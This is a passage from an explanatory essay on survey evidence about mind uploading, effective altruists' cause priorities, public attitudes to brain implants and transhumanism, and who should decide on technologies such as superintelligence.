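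These neuroscientists were judging whether a copy could behave like the original, while the philosophers were judging whether the original person would survive. A customer would need both to happen. Suppose, for illustration, that she gave a 40 percent chance to an accurate emulation and a one-in-three chance to surviving as one, roughly the share who chose survival among philosophers who chose either survival or death. Her overall chance would be about 13 percent, and the risks of bad preservation or the company going bankrupt in the next hundred years would lower it further.

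### Where effective altruists would put the money

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that grew out of effective altruism, regularly surveys the movement. In the 2024 survey, about 1,850 people rated how much of the movement's resources each cause should get. About 70 percent called AI risks a top or near-top priority, and about as many said the same of global health and poverty. AI risks got the very top rating from 35 percent, and global health and poverty from 30 percent. Biosecurity and animal welfare came next. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* notes that global health and poverty dominated the early surveys.

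Because respondents could call every cause a priority, Rethink Priorities also asked them to divide the movement's resources. On average they gave about 37 percent to causes that help people in the near term, 35 percent to longtermist causes and 24 percent to near-term work for animals. (The averages for all the categories add up to slightly more than 100 percent because some respondents left categories blank.) By this measure, effective altruists have not abandoned present welfare, since they would give more of the movement's resources to people and animals suffering now than to the long term.

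Critics can make a narrower complaint, that the most involved people favour longtermist causes. Those who described themselves as highly engaged gave 39 percent to longtermist causes and 30 percent to near-term human ones, while less engaged people gave 30 percent and 46 percent. Highly engaged people probably run more of the organisations and advise more of the donors, so their preferences are likely to have more influence.

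Part of this difference may come from people changing their minds as they get more involved. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* found that 42 percent of respondents had switched causes since joining, and that 57 percent of those, or about a quarter of all respondents, had moved away from global poverty. A person who joined to fight malaria could fairly say that the movement had led many of her colleagues to other causes. Surveys like these miss people who left because they disliked the change.

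Effective altruists' preferences don't match where the money goes. Moore estimates that in 2025 global health received half of it and animals a tenth. If the survey's respondents allocated all of it, health's share would fall and animals' share would more than double. But much of the health money comes through GiveWell, some of it from donors who have probably never thought of themselves as effective altruists.

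The label "longtermist" may also exaggerate how much people are thinking about the far future. Rethink Priorities' description of that category included global catastrophic risks, so someone who feared that AI would kill her children in 2035 had an obvious reason to choose it. Respondents were neutral on average about whether the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, with one group agreeing and another disagreeing. Those who agreed tended to rate AI risks more highly, so longtermism matters, but many effective altruists reject it.

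### Whether transhumanism is a minority view

The results don't directly measure transhumanist belief among effective altruists. Rethink Priorities came closest by asking whether most of the expected value in the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings. Respondents were mildly sceptical on average, and many strongly disagreed. This is some evidence against the criticism that effective altruism is transhumanism in disguise. But the question is about the source of future value, so a transhumanist who wanted to stay biological and live to 500 could also disagree. In reporting on an earlier survey, Moss and Schmiess mention anti-ageing research only among the causes that respondents suggested themselves.

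Public support for transhumanism depends on which part of it is in question. Brain chips for healthy people and uploading are both unpopular in the United States. Americans are more open to using technology to overcome the limits that come with age, and nearly two-thirds would support a brain chip for age-related mental decline. Philosophers' views also vary. Most accept human genetic engineering, and slightly more would choose immortality than refuse it, but only about a quarter think a person would survive being uploaded.

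On merging with AI, there is therefore good support for Cremer and Kemp's argument that an uncommon set of values shouldn't decide what counts as a threat to everybody. Their point about consequentialism is weaker, because the main alternatives are minority views too. In the 2020 survey, 31 percent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, 32 percent towards duty-based ethics and 37 percent towards virtue ethics. The best response is probably to avoid letting any single theory define a catastrophe.

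### How far to trust the answers

UPI (2016) reported a Pew survey in which 32 percent of Americans wanted a brain chip, compared with 20 percent in a survey five years later. But the surveys described the chip's benefits differently. The wording in the earlier survey, described in Pew Research Center's *Public opinion on the future use of brain implants*, was "much improved" mental abilities, while the later wording was only an ability to process information better. We therefore can't tell how much of the fall came from people changing their minds.

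Familiarity might make people more favourable to brain chips for enhancement. In 2021, 19 percent of Americans who had heard of the chips thought them a good idea, compared with 13 percent of all adults, but 55 percent of those who had heard of them still thought them a bad one. Hardly any of them had met a person with a chip, however. Meeting someone who controls a computer by thought might be more persuasive than reading an article, though it might also make people more aware of the drawbacks.

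Implant sales wouldn't settle whether people want them either. If the six in ten who expect social pressure are right, millions might get implants to keep their jobs and still wish that nobody had invented them. Polls taken before the technology arrives at least record what people think while refusing is still easy.

Even a reliable poll doesn't show who is entitled to decide. The 78 percent who don't want a brain chip have good reason to refuse one, but their reluctance alone is no reason to forbid it to the 20 percent who do. A ban needs a further argument that implants harm others, for example through unfair competition for work. Superintelligence is different because nobody could opt out of an extinction it caused, so a majority that objects to building it has a much stronger claim to be obeyed than one that only dislikes other people's implants.
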